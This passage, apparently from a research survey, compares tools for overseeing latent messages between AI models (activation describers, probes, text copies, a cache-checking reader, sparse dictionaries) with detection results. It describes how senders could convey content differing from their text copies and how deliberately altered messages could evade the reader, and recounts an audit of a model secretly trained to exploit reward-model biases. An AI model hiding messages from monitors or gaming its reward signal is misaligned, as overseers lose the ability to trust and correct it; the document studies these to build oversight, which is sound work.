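A describer can also succeed by reconstructing the text that the sender read and answering from that, a possibility that *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* examines. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), one model reconstructs text from the activation, and another answers questions using only that text. An overseer can then see which words an answer is based on, though those words may be wrong. The approach is harder to apply to hidden steps, which have no original text to reconstruct.

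### Probes and text copies

An overseer with a short list of concerns may need only a probe for each. Bauer and colleagues found that their oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes, even after extra training on narrow tasks. However, a probe for harmful requests won't reveal that the sender has copied a password.

A text copy covers everything the sender chooses to write, but the receiver doesn't read it. The sender could write "half a metre" while its vectors convey one metre, and the solver would still answer 12. A link can also change the message after the sender has written the copy, so a copy from the planner might not have revealed the weaker refusals that Huzaifa and colleagues found. Making the receiver rely on the text alone would solve the problem but give up the latent channel. Writing copies also takes time, although the overseer could request them for only a sample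 of messages.

The strongest test on actual latent messages checks them against a public text. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen3-4B send another a KV cache containing private facts, along with a public statement that should agree with them. Changing one of the facts shifted the probability of the receiver's target answer by 13.8 percentage points, so the receiver was using the message. The researchers then replaced some caches with versions that had one fact changed, but kept the public statements the same.

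Their reader is a small transformer that scores possible answers instead of writing text. It breaks the public statement into 16 questions and calculates how well the cache supports the expected answers:

agreement = (1/16) Σ log p(expected answerᵢ | cache)

With two questions, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would give an agreement of about −0.16. If the cache contradicted the first answer, lowering its probability to 0.05, the agreement would fall to about −1.61. The reader raises an alarm when the agreement is below a threshold set on unaltered messages.

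| Method | Substitutions caught with 5% false alarms | With 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Public text alone | 0% | 0% |
| Simple neural probe | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Small transformer reader | 93.1% | 83.9% |
| Attention probe | 97.9% | 92.8% |

The text alone was useless for detecting the mismatch because it stayed the same whichever cache the sender delivered. A probe that learns which parts of the cache to attend to detected the mismatch best, although it answered the individual factual questions less accurately than the transformer reader (71.0% against 99.5%).

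Wang and colleagues also compared their reader with a LatentQA-style describer on hidden steps. A small GPT-2 model solved mathematics problems in six hidden steps, and both methods had to pick its final answer from four options. The describer was right 76.8% of the time and the reader 76.1%, but the reader used 437 to 648 times less computation across the two tasks in the comparison. But the reader needs a list of possible answers, so it could not have revealed a topic no one had thought to ask about.

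The message test used artificial facts and the same model at both ends, so it doesn't show how well the method would work between Llama and Qwen. The false-alarm rate is guaranteed only for messages like those used to set the threshold. Because the reader uses a compressed version of the cache, someone who deliberately altered a message could often avoid detection.

### What the dictionary would add

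A dictionary's main advantage over a probe is that it can reveal things nobody asked about, as when Jiralerspong and Bricken came across GPT-OSS's feature for copyright refusals. An NLA can do this too, and it has a measurable reconstruction error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting true claims from an NLA's description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true. With a dictionary, the overseer can remove one feature and calculate exactly how the reconstruction changes.

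A fixed list of features is also easier to use at scale. The same state always gives the same feature strengths, while descriptions vary in wording from one sample to the next, so an overseer can more easily count a feature across a million messages and notice when it becomes more common. Writing a 200-token description with a two-billion-parameter model also takes roughly 400 billion multiplications, about 6,000 times as many as the roughly 67 million needed to encode a state of 2,048 numbers with 32,768 features.

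The list is hard for a human to read because SharedSAE gives 128 entries per position, most without a dependable label, and the entries don't show how the concepts relate. "The planner distrusts the critic" and "the critic distrusts the planner" could both activate features for the planner, the critic and distrust. Unless the dictionary has a feature for the whole relation, the overseer would have to work out who distrusts whom from the order of positions or the entries' strengths. A sentence can state the relation directly, though the sentence may be wrong.

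Training compute is a weaker objection than it seems. Attaching a model to SharedSAE took less than 50 minutes on one GPU, while one pass through both training stages of *Universal Activation Verbalizer* took about 14 GPU-hours. Probes need much less compute than either. For a dictionary, labelling tens of thousands of features and checking the labels takes more resources than training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with SAEs in an audit. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known biases in the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. AI auditors with an NLA could identify this motive even without access to the training data, but auditors with an SAE did not do so reliably. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

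The comparison somewhat favours the NLA, which began as a copy of the audited model and so had already learned about the biases, while the SAE was trained only on hidden states from general text. Both tools were used on a single model, and no known study has compared a shared dictionary with describers or probes on messages between different models. Still, the result suggests that a describer may be better at finding an unexpected idea that spans many features.

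An overseer could use a describer to suggest what a message contains and a dictionary to check the suggestion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar when Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although its calculator had returned 492. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The researchers then traced sparse features and found that one for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question.
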